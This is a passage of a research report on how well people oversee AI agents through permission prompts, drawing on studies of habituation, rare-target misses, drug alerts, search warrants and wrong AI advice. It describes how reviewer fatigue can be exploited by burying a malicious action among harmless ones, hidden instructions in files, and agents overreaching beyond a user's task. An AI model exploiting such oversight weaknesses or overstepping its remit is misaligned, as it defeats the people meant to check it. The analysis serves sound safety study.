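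Yan's experiment suggests that making wrong actions more common may do little to lower the approval rate unless people are warned. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts when people reviewed everything and 70% when the model sorted first, yet the approval rate did not fall. With only ten prompts to answer, people may not have had time to learn that most of them were wrong. In ordinary use, wrong proposals are rare and nobody warns people about them. Anthropic's experiment is closer to ordinary use in this respect, which is a reason to treat the lower rates in the table as optimistic.

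Approval also depends on how plainly a proposal shows what is wrong with it. The game allows a fairer comparison here because the same kind of player faced every type of threat. Players approved 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole file system, but 35% of commands that read passwords and keys the agent had no reason to read. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which 65% approved. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and the agent's log showed the script just above the prompt. The name looked routine, and most players evidently didn't read the log.

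Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people depended on outward signs. Participants readily recognised faulty code when the automatic checks failed, but the effect was brief. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success on individual hidden defects ranging from 8% to 75%. Even an obvious danger can be missed by someone who isn't reading, which may be why Anthropic's testers approved so many commands that the company considered clearly dangerous.

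Some wrong actions get through because people like them. In Yan's experiment, nearly everyone allowed the airport call, which had a clear purpose given the user's calendar, inbox and trip. Posting the user's travel plans in public had no clear purpose, and most people could see the risk. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He (2025) tested 248 people with agents that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Participants easily misjudged how far to trust an agent when its plan seemed plausible. Since overreach often looks helpful, the average approval rate across Yan's seven actions could understate how often people approve overreach in practice.

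Studies conflict on whether expertise helps people catch an AI agent's errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only seven in the advanced group. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Li and colleagues report the opposite pattern, which they call an "Expert's Paradox". Among people who had seen only the disclaimer, 6.8% of those with advanced technical expertise noticed something odd, compared with 9.6% of the others. With groups of 69 and 114, that gap could be chance. The better supported conclusion is that skill helps people judge the work itself, such as when they look for a fault in a program. It may help much less when the fault lies outside what they are examining, such as a hidden instruction in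 a file that the agent has read.

None of these experiments put the participants' own money, files or reputation at risk, and real stakes could make people more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, reports that how closely practitioners watch an agent depends partly on how risky the task feels, and also on trust, time and fatigue. But a programmer at work may have less time and be more tired than a volunteer in a short experiment.

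In Li and colleagues' experiment, recognising that a task was serious did little to help people spot problems. They rated the medical task, in which a tampered questionnaire distorted a diagnosis, as the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but only 7.3% noticed that anything was wrong.

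## What happens to judgement as requests multiply?

A programmer who answers 200 permission prompts a day may judge the last one less well than the first, for at least four reasons. People often miss things that rarely appear (the low-prevalence effect), so someone who has seen only harmless commands may overlook a dangerous one. People also pay less attention to a request after many similar ones (habituation). Sustained work causes fatigue, even if every request looks different. Time pressure can make even a rested and alert reviewer cut a check short. These causes call for different remedies. For example, a break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't make dangerous commands more common.

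### Missing what rarely appears

Psychologists study the low-prevalence effect with visual search tasks, in which people report whether an image contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. In the classic experiment, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%. People then missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners.

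*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The equivalent at an approval gate is a reviewer who becomes more reluctant to refuse requests but not reliably worse at telling bad ones from sound ones. The true shift may be smaller than the pooled average, because small studies tended to show the largest shifts and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

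Some of this shift is sensible. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, one request in 1,000 is wrong, and approving a wrong request is 50 times as bad as refusing a sound one. The threshold that does the least total harm then lets through about 69% of the wrong requests. If approving a wrong request is 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold lets through only 16% of them, but the reviewer must also refuse 16% of the sound ones. The programmer with 200 prompts a day would then make about 32 needless refusals. A reviewer who misses rare dangers may therefore be weighing the odds reasonably but underestimating how bad a mistake would be.

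Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each search whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people do the reverse and see the rare category in more and more cases. Programmers get lopsided feedback, because an approved command that does no visible damage seems to confirm their decision, but they never learn what a refused command would have done. This probably pushes them towards approval, although the experiments used images and simple shapes rather than commands.

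A recent experiment challenges the idea that a higher threshold explains most of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Once the researchers accounted for these answers, knowing how rare the target was did little to help them predict who would miss it. They still think rarity has some direct effect, because the competing explanations fitted the data almost equally well. If permission prompts work the same way, some reviewers miss dangerous commands because a long run of harmless ones has bored them and they are thinking about something else.

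### Repetition and false alarms

Habituation can begin quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with later exposures. A warning that changed its appearance held attention better, which suggests that people habituated partly because the warnings looked the same each time.

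Less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, and people outside the laboratory have heeded many warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, but about 70% of Chrome's.

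Most of these rates are far below the 86% of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command. One likely reason is that a browser warns users only when it has detected something suspicious, while a coding agent in a manual mode also asks permission for routine work. The agent's prompt itself gives the user little reason to think this request is worse than the last.

Warnings become less effective when most of them are false alarms. Weinberger and Felt explain in *A Week to Remember* that badly configured websites and networks cause many warnings about insecure connections, and that people who keep seeing them may come to ignore a warning about a real attack. They varied how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to override a warning, from one browsing session to three months, and recorded 1.6 million warnings. Users heeded between 56% and 70% of them, depending on the setting.

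That difference could arise without people paying more attention. Someone who visits the same misconfigured site every day and always continues adds seven overrides a week if the browser asks daily, but only one if it remembers the answer for a week. Remembering the answer improves the measured rate, and an agent's "don't ask again" button can change its approval rate in the same way.

Later research also questioned whether habituation is the main reason people ignore warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had responded to a real warning. Their reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. Self-reports may understate habituation, since people who barely noticed a warning may invent a reason afterwards, but the survey is still a good reason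 not to attribute every careless click to habituation.

The closest long-term evidence on AI agents comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

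Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the researchers did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. They acknowledge that the extra approvals could be justified if it had. The median time between a pull request opening and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that requests waited longer in a queue, not that reviewers read them more slowly.

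### Tiredness and haste

Fatigue is hard to separate from the low-prevalence effect because a long shift usually also contains a long run of harmless items. Either could explain why factory inspectors' thresholds change late in a shift. Caruso and colleagues recount early experiments by Colquhoun and Baddeley in which people had to notice unusual sights or sounds, and making these less common changed only the threshold.

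Results from such watchkeeping tasks may not carry over to approval gates. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments were brief, so a moment's inattention could make someone miss one for good. A medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A permission prompt that waits for an answer also stays visible, so a tired programmer can reread it before responding, although they don't have to.

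The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between searches limited to under six seconds and untimed ones, but they warn that the timed searches often used simpler displays. Forcing people to respond more slowly reduced the low-prevalence effect in one study they cite, but not in the experiments in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A programmer with a deadline is likely to face rare targets, demands for speed and stress together, a combination that *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes as underexplored.

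Speed alone isn't proof of carelessness. Weinberger and Felt found that in half of the cases where Chrome users continued past an insecure-connection warning, they did so within 1.7 seconds. That is too little time to read much, but enough to recognise a warning about a familiar site.

### Why Anthropic's testers refused less often later on

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked a constant share throughout, which suggests the later commands were no harder to recognise, at least for a model.

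Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline may reflect differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late, as well as fatigue. Testers who read every prompt get through fewer in a given time, so those who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who had clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the number of testers in each group nor the vendor's method for choosing when to show the command, so nobody can tell from it how much of the drop comes from selection.

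If the testers' behaviour did change, habituation and the low-prevalence effect explain it at least as well as fatigue. By Anthropic's account, developers can face dozens or hundreds of such decisions in a day, so 50 is not an extreme load. But after 50 decisions, a tester had seen the same kind of prompt 50 times and presumably no dangerous commands. An experiment could separate the causes by giving some testers a break before the dangerous command, showing others a prompt with a new layout, and showing a third group several dangerous commands early on. It would also need to record refusals of harmless commands to calculate d′.

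Whatever caused the decline, it raises expected harm by only about a seventh if nothing else changes, since the unsafe approval rate rose from 83% to 95%. Shorter sessions would not have made these testers good reviewers, because they were already approving most of the dangerous commands at the start.

### Users who turn the prompts off

Many users get rid of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing shell commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Users have an obvious motive, because they approve 97% of prompts, so nearly every interruption ends with the agent doing what it was going to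 do anyway.

Clicking "don't ask again" turns one decision into a lasting permission, even if the user only wanted to get back to work. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A programmer who has approved 30 Python scripts has not necessarily decided that every future script is safe.

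Some of these users later lose files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of how agents handled files and links 105 of them to user review. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. We can't tell from these counts how much riskier it is to work without prompts, because nobody knows how many people did so without losing anything.

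Users who were already approving nearly everything lose little protection by turning the prompts off. Others may be replacing one kind of supervision with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than others did, but also interrupted the agent more often. This is evidence that they hadn't simply lost interest in oversight. The data don't show whether they interrupted soon enough, and interrupting can't stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

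### When asking about fewer actions is safer

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, a system that asks about everything could be less safe than one that asks selectively. Turan turned this idea into a simulation. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. It depends on the load, ℓ, which is the number of requests reviewed so far, and on a capacity, C, after which performance declines:

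r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, to 80% at the 35th and 60% at the 45th. It reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

Turan applied this to the 125 deliberately difficult actions described earlier, of which 83 counted as dangerous. A guard gave each action a risk score, sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and let the rest run. At a capacity of 25, the best threshold sent 64% of the actions for review, and 42% of the dangerous ones (about 35) got through. When the guard sent everything, 57% (about 47) got through.

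The result for full review follows almost directly from the formula. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the 125 requests, the reviewer would have missed about 52% of them. The reported figure is 57%, which suggests that dangerous actions were more common among the later requests, when the reviewer was least reliable.

The extra requests do harm in this model only because some of them come before a dangerous one. If the guard could put the riskiest actions first, it could send all the others afterwards without adding harm. An agent usually can't do this, because it has to propose actions in the order the work requires.

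An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a cautious guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, the malicious action had a 40% chance of getting through after 50 harmless ones. With a guard that sent only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until about 100 harmless actions, then began to rise.

Turan stresses that this is a simulation and that the fatigue curve is an assumption, not a measurement of real people. If reviewers are assumed to get steadily worse, it isn't surprising that sending them too many requests becomes harmful. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, even overnight. Turan had labelled 52 of the 83 "dangerous" actions as needing approval, not as forbidden, so a human reviewer might have been right to approve some of them.

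The curve also starts with a perfect reviewer, but Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Sending them fewer requests would be worthwhile if it kept that rate at 17% instead of 5%, unless the guard let more than about 70% of the dangerous commands run without review. Even at 17%, they would still approve at least 83% of the dangerous commands sent to them. Cutting the number of requests helps most when the reviewer can recognise a wrong action.

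### Does using agents erode the skill needed to check them?

Rest can relieve fatigue, but it can't restore knowledge that a reviewer has lost or never acquired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that relying on agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

Their argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. People keep a skill by using it, and automation leaves them fewer chances to do so. The operator handles only the rare cases that the system can't, which are often the hardest, and has had little recent practice. A programmer would lose practice in writing code, finding faults and learning how the parts of a project fit together. Someone who no longer does these things may not recognise that a proposed command will delete the wrong data, however carefully they read it. In signal detection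 terms, this loss of skill would lower d′, whereas rarity mainly shifts the threshold.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research on loss of skill, reduced critical thinking and overreliance on AI. They also cite interviews in which developers felt distant from the code they had to review and treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. One brain-recording study found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well.

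This evidence makes the argument plausible, but most of it doesn't measure the skill in question. Students may understand a program poorly because they didn't write it, without having become worse at reading programs in general. Weaker connectivity during an essay may mean only that the task took less effort. Dissanayake and colleagues tested something closer to oversight, and found that people who often delegated work to agents were no better at fixing hidden defects than people who rarely delegated. If frequent delegation had badly damaged their skill, one might expect them to have done worse. But the experiment was small, and people who delegated often may have differed from the others to begin with.

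Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, often as part of a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This is a good argument that supervising agents is hard, but it doesn't show that people lose skill by doing it. Some developers may learn from an agent's work, especially if they keep writing code themselves. A direct test would randomly assign programmers to work with or without agents for several months, then ask them all to review the same proposals, some with planted faults.

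Careless approval could also change the agents. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired reviewer's quick approval may count as a sign of good work. Training could then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, even if nobody intended it. They present this as a possibility, not as something they have observed. It would be a serious problem for any company that trains agents on its users' approvals, because many of those approvals would come from the least attentive users.

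## What do approval duties in medicine, law and insurance show?

Doctors, judges and insurance reviewers approved proposals as part of their jobs long before AI agents existed, and critics have accused all of them of rubber-stamping. Critics usually base this on how quickly and how often they approve, which is weak evidence, as it is for permission prompts. Better evidence comes from rechecking approved cases to find those the reviewer should have refused.

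### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software may warn that the dose is too high, the patient is allergic or the drug interacts with another. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. An override is like approving an action that a monitor has flagged, except that the doctor is judging their own proposal.

Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts in the 23 studies that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi Arabian hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of them. Inpatient orders set off 323 alerts for every 100 drugs.

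In many of the reviewed studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses later checked a selection of overrides against guidelines and patients' records. The override rate was a poor predictor of their findings. The table shows results from one of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, on outpatient care.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
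| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85% | 57% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were judged wrong to override about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. Allergy alerts are often false alarms, for example when the patient has already taken the drug safely.

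The verdicts also depend on who sets the standard. For interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies. Assessors within a study usually agreed closely, but the studies used different criteria and had different mixes of alerts.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* allows a rough estimate of the unsafe approval rate. Prescribers in American primary care accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts and overrode the rest. Assessors judged 338 of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical and every accepted alert was justified, prescribers went ahead with about a third of the orders they should have changed. The true rate would be higher if some of the accepted alerts were needless. It could be lower because the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often.

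Five studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined patient outcomes, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. This suggests the assessors were identifying real mistakes. But the overrides may not have caused all of the extra harm, since very ill patients may be more likely both to need risky drugs and to suffer adverse events.

Clinicians respond differently when alerts are rarer and more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 63% of the warnings, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing habituation. They accepted 40% when the patient's record showed an earlier painkiller of this kind, and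 the published counts imply that they accepted 96% when it did not. People who clicked without reading would not have produced such a large difference, whether or not an earlier prescription is a good reason to ignore the warning.

### Search warrants

In the United States, police who want to search a home generally need a warrant from a judge. An officer explains in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, why there is probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. Utah's electronic system records when the judge opens and decides each application. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these records to study 33,465 applications to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and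 a tenth of approvals took less than one minute.

Utah's judiciary disputes the study, saying that the underlying data contain errors and that the judiciary's own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant (KSL NewsRadio, *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the study's three minutes is a median, and a few very long reviews can raise an average far above the median. De Figueiredo and colleagues' own average was almost 23 minutes, which fell to about nine after they removed 17 extreme cases.

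There are innocent explanations for some of the quick approvals. Court officials told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that a judge may already have read and rejected an earlier version, or that an officer may have submitted several applications with the same facts. When De Figueiredo and colleagues excluded resubmissions and near-duplicates in separate checks, their main results barely changed. Much of an affidavit is also standard text. Among approvals that took a minute or less, the typical factual part was 438 words long and the typical review took 43 seconds, which would be enough time for a fast skim. But one judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search without knocking, based on almost 2,700 words of dense facts. Reading them all in that time would mean reading about 3,500 words a minute, which nobody does.

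De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what share of applications deserved approval. They read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found "several" with weak or inadequate grounds, but don't give a count. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA from two people in the car, but didn't explain what the DNA would show. In another sample of 40 very fast approvals, one warrant, approved in 39 seconds, let police seize a rose gold iPhone but didn't name its owner. The researchers thought this error was probably harmless. Utah's courts hadn't kept the rejected applications, so nobody could check whether judges had refused sound ones.

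The differences between judges are more troubling. Within the same district, some approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80%. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they did this mainly with weak applications, lenient judges would have received more of those, narrowing the gap in approval rates. The lenient judges were therefore probably approving some applications that their colleagues would have refused, although the strict judges may have been wrong to refuse them.

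### Claims denied in batches

At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors approved proposals to refuse payment, so a mistaken approval would leave a patient with a bill that the insurer should have paid. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that a system called PXDX let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor quoted by Becker's in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. According to ProPublica, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

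This is rubber-stamping, since nobody can assess a medical case in 1.2 seconds with the file closed. Even so, many of the denials may have been correct. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. If a plan excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, software can detect this by comparing two codes, and a doctor who read the whole file would reach the same answer. But if the decision depends on whether the patient needed the test, the codes may leave out relevant facts.

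Appeals provide some evidence of mistakes, although not about PXDX itself. According to ProPublica, a congressional committee chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the federal health programme for older people) appealed about one in five denials of requests for treatment, and that about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. This means about 16% of all those denials were overturned. Mistakes could be much less common among the denials that weren't appealed, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

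Most wrong denials probably remain in place. American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS. An insurer that counted only successful appeals as errors would therefore appear to make very few.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for internal documents in May 2023, when several state and federal regulators were already examining the practice. Two members of Cigna plans also sued in federal court in California. They allege that Cigna broke state rules by failing to give claims a "thorough, fair, and objective" review and that the system often denied medically necessary care. The first allegation is easier to test because the time records bear on it directly, while finding out how often the denials were wrong would require reviewing the files.

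### Laws that require a human overseer

Governments often respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to supervise them. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argues that people generally can't do the supervising the policies expect of them. He also argues that the requirement makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

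The claim about false security is more important, because even a poor reviewer reduces harm if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. Suppose reviewers stop half of an algorithm's harmful errors. If the promise of human review leads agencies to adopt more than twice as many equally harmful algorithms, total harm goes up. Green's survey of policies can't show how often this happens, since that would require knowing which algorithms agencies would have rejected without the promise of human review.

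Lawmakers continue to rely on human review. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) finds this reliance in the United States, both in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in new state legislation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

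Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a company could provide a stop button and a warning about automation bias without testing its reviewers on wrong outputs. These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, the law firm VdA gives the date as 2 August 2028. An agent that tidies an online shop's database would not normally count as high-risk.

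### Deterrence and responsibility

Defenders of formal approval can reply that it also prevents harm before review, because people who expect scrutiny may not submit their worst ideas. In the estimate of expected harm, this would lower the prevalence of wrong proposals rather than the unsafe approval rate, so a study of the reviewer's decisions would not detect it.

An article on electronic warrants in Tech Policy Press argues that the older, slower procedure discouraged officers from applying without strong grounds, because they had to take the time and trouble to go before a judge and answer questions. A 1985 study cited by De Figueiredo and colleagues supports part of this argument. In the 84 warrant proceedings observed, the median review took two minutes and twelve seconds. If judges were no slower when officers came in person, any extra deterrence probably came from the officer's effort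 and the prospect of questions.

Some Utah officers wait for a lenient judge, so they clearly respond to the prospect of refusal. Deterrence can still fail, because an officer who expects a refusal may change when they submit a request without changing what it says. Judges did not approve about 10% of applications at first, but they approved roughly 70% of those after resubmission. Some officers presumably added missing facts. Others may simply have kept trying, and one application was submitted 17 times.

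Approval also assigns responsibility, because a signature identifies someone who can be asked to explain the decision. This has little effect if nobody asks. De Figueiredo and colleagues note that American judges are immune from claims for damages over the warrants they approve, and seldom learn whether a search found anything. Defendants can ask a court to exclude the evidence, but de Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study of 7,500 criminal cases in which requests to exclude physical evidence succeeded in only 0.69%. They suggest random audits of judges' decisions, which would make judges more accountable for what they sign without slowing every application. Green's objection applies more to systems where the signer has little power to change a bad process, as may have been true of an individual doctor at Cigna.

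### Lessons for AI agents

Hospital alerts are the closest match for permission prompts, because both interrupt someone in the middle of another task and most require no change of plan. The medical evidence suggests that designers should assess each kind of prompt separately, since a high approval rate may be right for one kind and dangerous for another. An agent's prompts may be harder to judge than drug alerts, which at least identify a specific danger.

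Warrant review shows that people can rush approvals even when they receive few requests. The average Utah judge handled 281 applications in almost three years, fewer than a programmer with 200 prompts a day would face in two days. The judges had other urgent duties while on call, but their example is still a reason to doubt that fewer prompts alone would produce careful reading. The low-prevalence effect may also be stronger for the programmer if wrong commands are rarer than weak warrant applications.

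Judges who approve warrants and users who approve an agent's actions also both depend on the proposer's account. A warrant judge normally hears only from the police, because warning the suspect would defeat the search. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite the 2020 raid in which Louisville police killed Breonna Taylor, and report that investigators later found officers had lied under oath to obtain the warrant. Even a careful reader can't reliably spot a false statement that fits everything else on the page. An agent's user is often better placed than the judge, because the user can open the database or file and check.

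Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. An insurer can pay a wrongly denied claim later, but a patient can't undo taking a drug, and a court that excludes evidence can't restore the privacy of the person whose home police searched. An AI agent's deletion of a file may be easier to reverse than any of these if a backup exists. However, an agent usually acts within moments of approval. A pharmacist may query a prescription before the patient takes the drug, and an officer may notice a mistake in a warrant before using it, but a deletion command leaves no time for such checks unless engineers build in a delay.

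Deterrence probably carries over least well to AI agents. A police officer requesting a warrant swears to the facts and may lose time, reputation or a case if the request is bad. An agent has no career to protect and can reword and resubmit a request with almost no effort. Its developers can train it to propose fewer wrong actions, though not by rewarding approvals alone. The company that sells the agent can lose money and reputation, but whether that makes it careful depends partly on whether it is held responsible for mistaken approvals or can blame the user who clicked "allow".

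## How does a plausible but wrong AI recommendation change a person's judgement?

Checking a proposal from scratch takes time, so reviewers often look for signs of trouble instead, such as an unfamiliar address, a claim that contradicts an earlier one, or a program that fails a simple test. This often works because careless work tends to show such signs. A plausible wrong answer shows none of them, so the reviewer may have to redo much of the work to find the mistake.

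*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in its explanations. If the model explains the same wrong answer consistently, people lose that warning sign even though the answer is still wrong.

Wrong advice can also make people abandon a correct answer they already had. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to think about. A programmer who gets a permission prompt in the middle of another task is in that position.

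### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest drops in accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a standard scale. They saw a suggested grade beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

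*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, in which nine people checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), both with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, and the correct response was to rate the scan as unremarkable.

| Task | Reader's experience | Correct without wrong advice | Correct with wrong advice |
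|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms | Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms | High | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans | Low | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Brain scans | Moderate | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Brain scans | High | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of each gap may come from the right suggestions helping radiologists. The brain-scan figures compare results with and without AI, but each figure is based on only 30 readings.

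Experience helped in both experiments, but very experienced radiologists still lost 37 percentage points on mammograms, while very experienced readers lost nothing on brain scans. Chance could account for some of the difference. The type of advice may also matter, because a mark on a scan shows an expert exactly where to look and a suggested grade doesn't.

Language models can also mislead doctors, even those trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

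Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The doctors with unaltered recommendations also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group, a gap of 18 points after adjustment.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were unaltered. If the unaltered recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the wrong ones lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points and the share of correct first diagnoses by about 37 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong recommendations was probably larger. The trial had no group that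 worked without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The study recorded a doctor's answer to each question before showing the answer chosen by CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites the passages it used. The doctors rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

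The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. The doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of these (35%). Overall accuracy still improved because CORA was wrong in only about one decision in eight.

### Do explanations expose the mistake?

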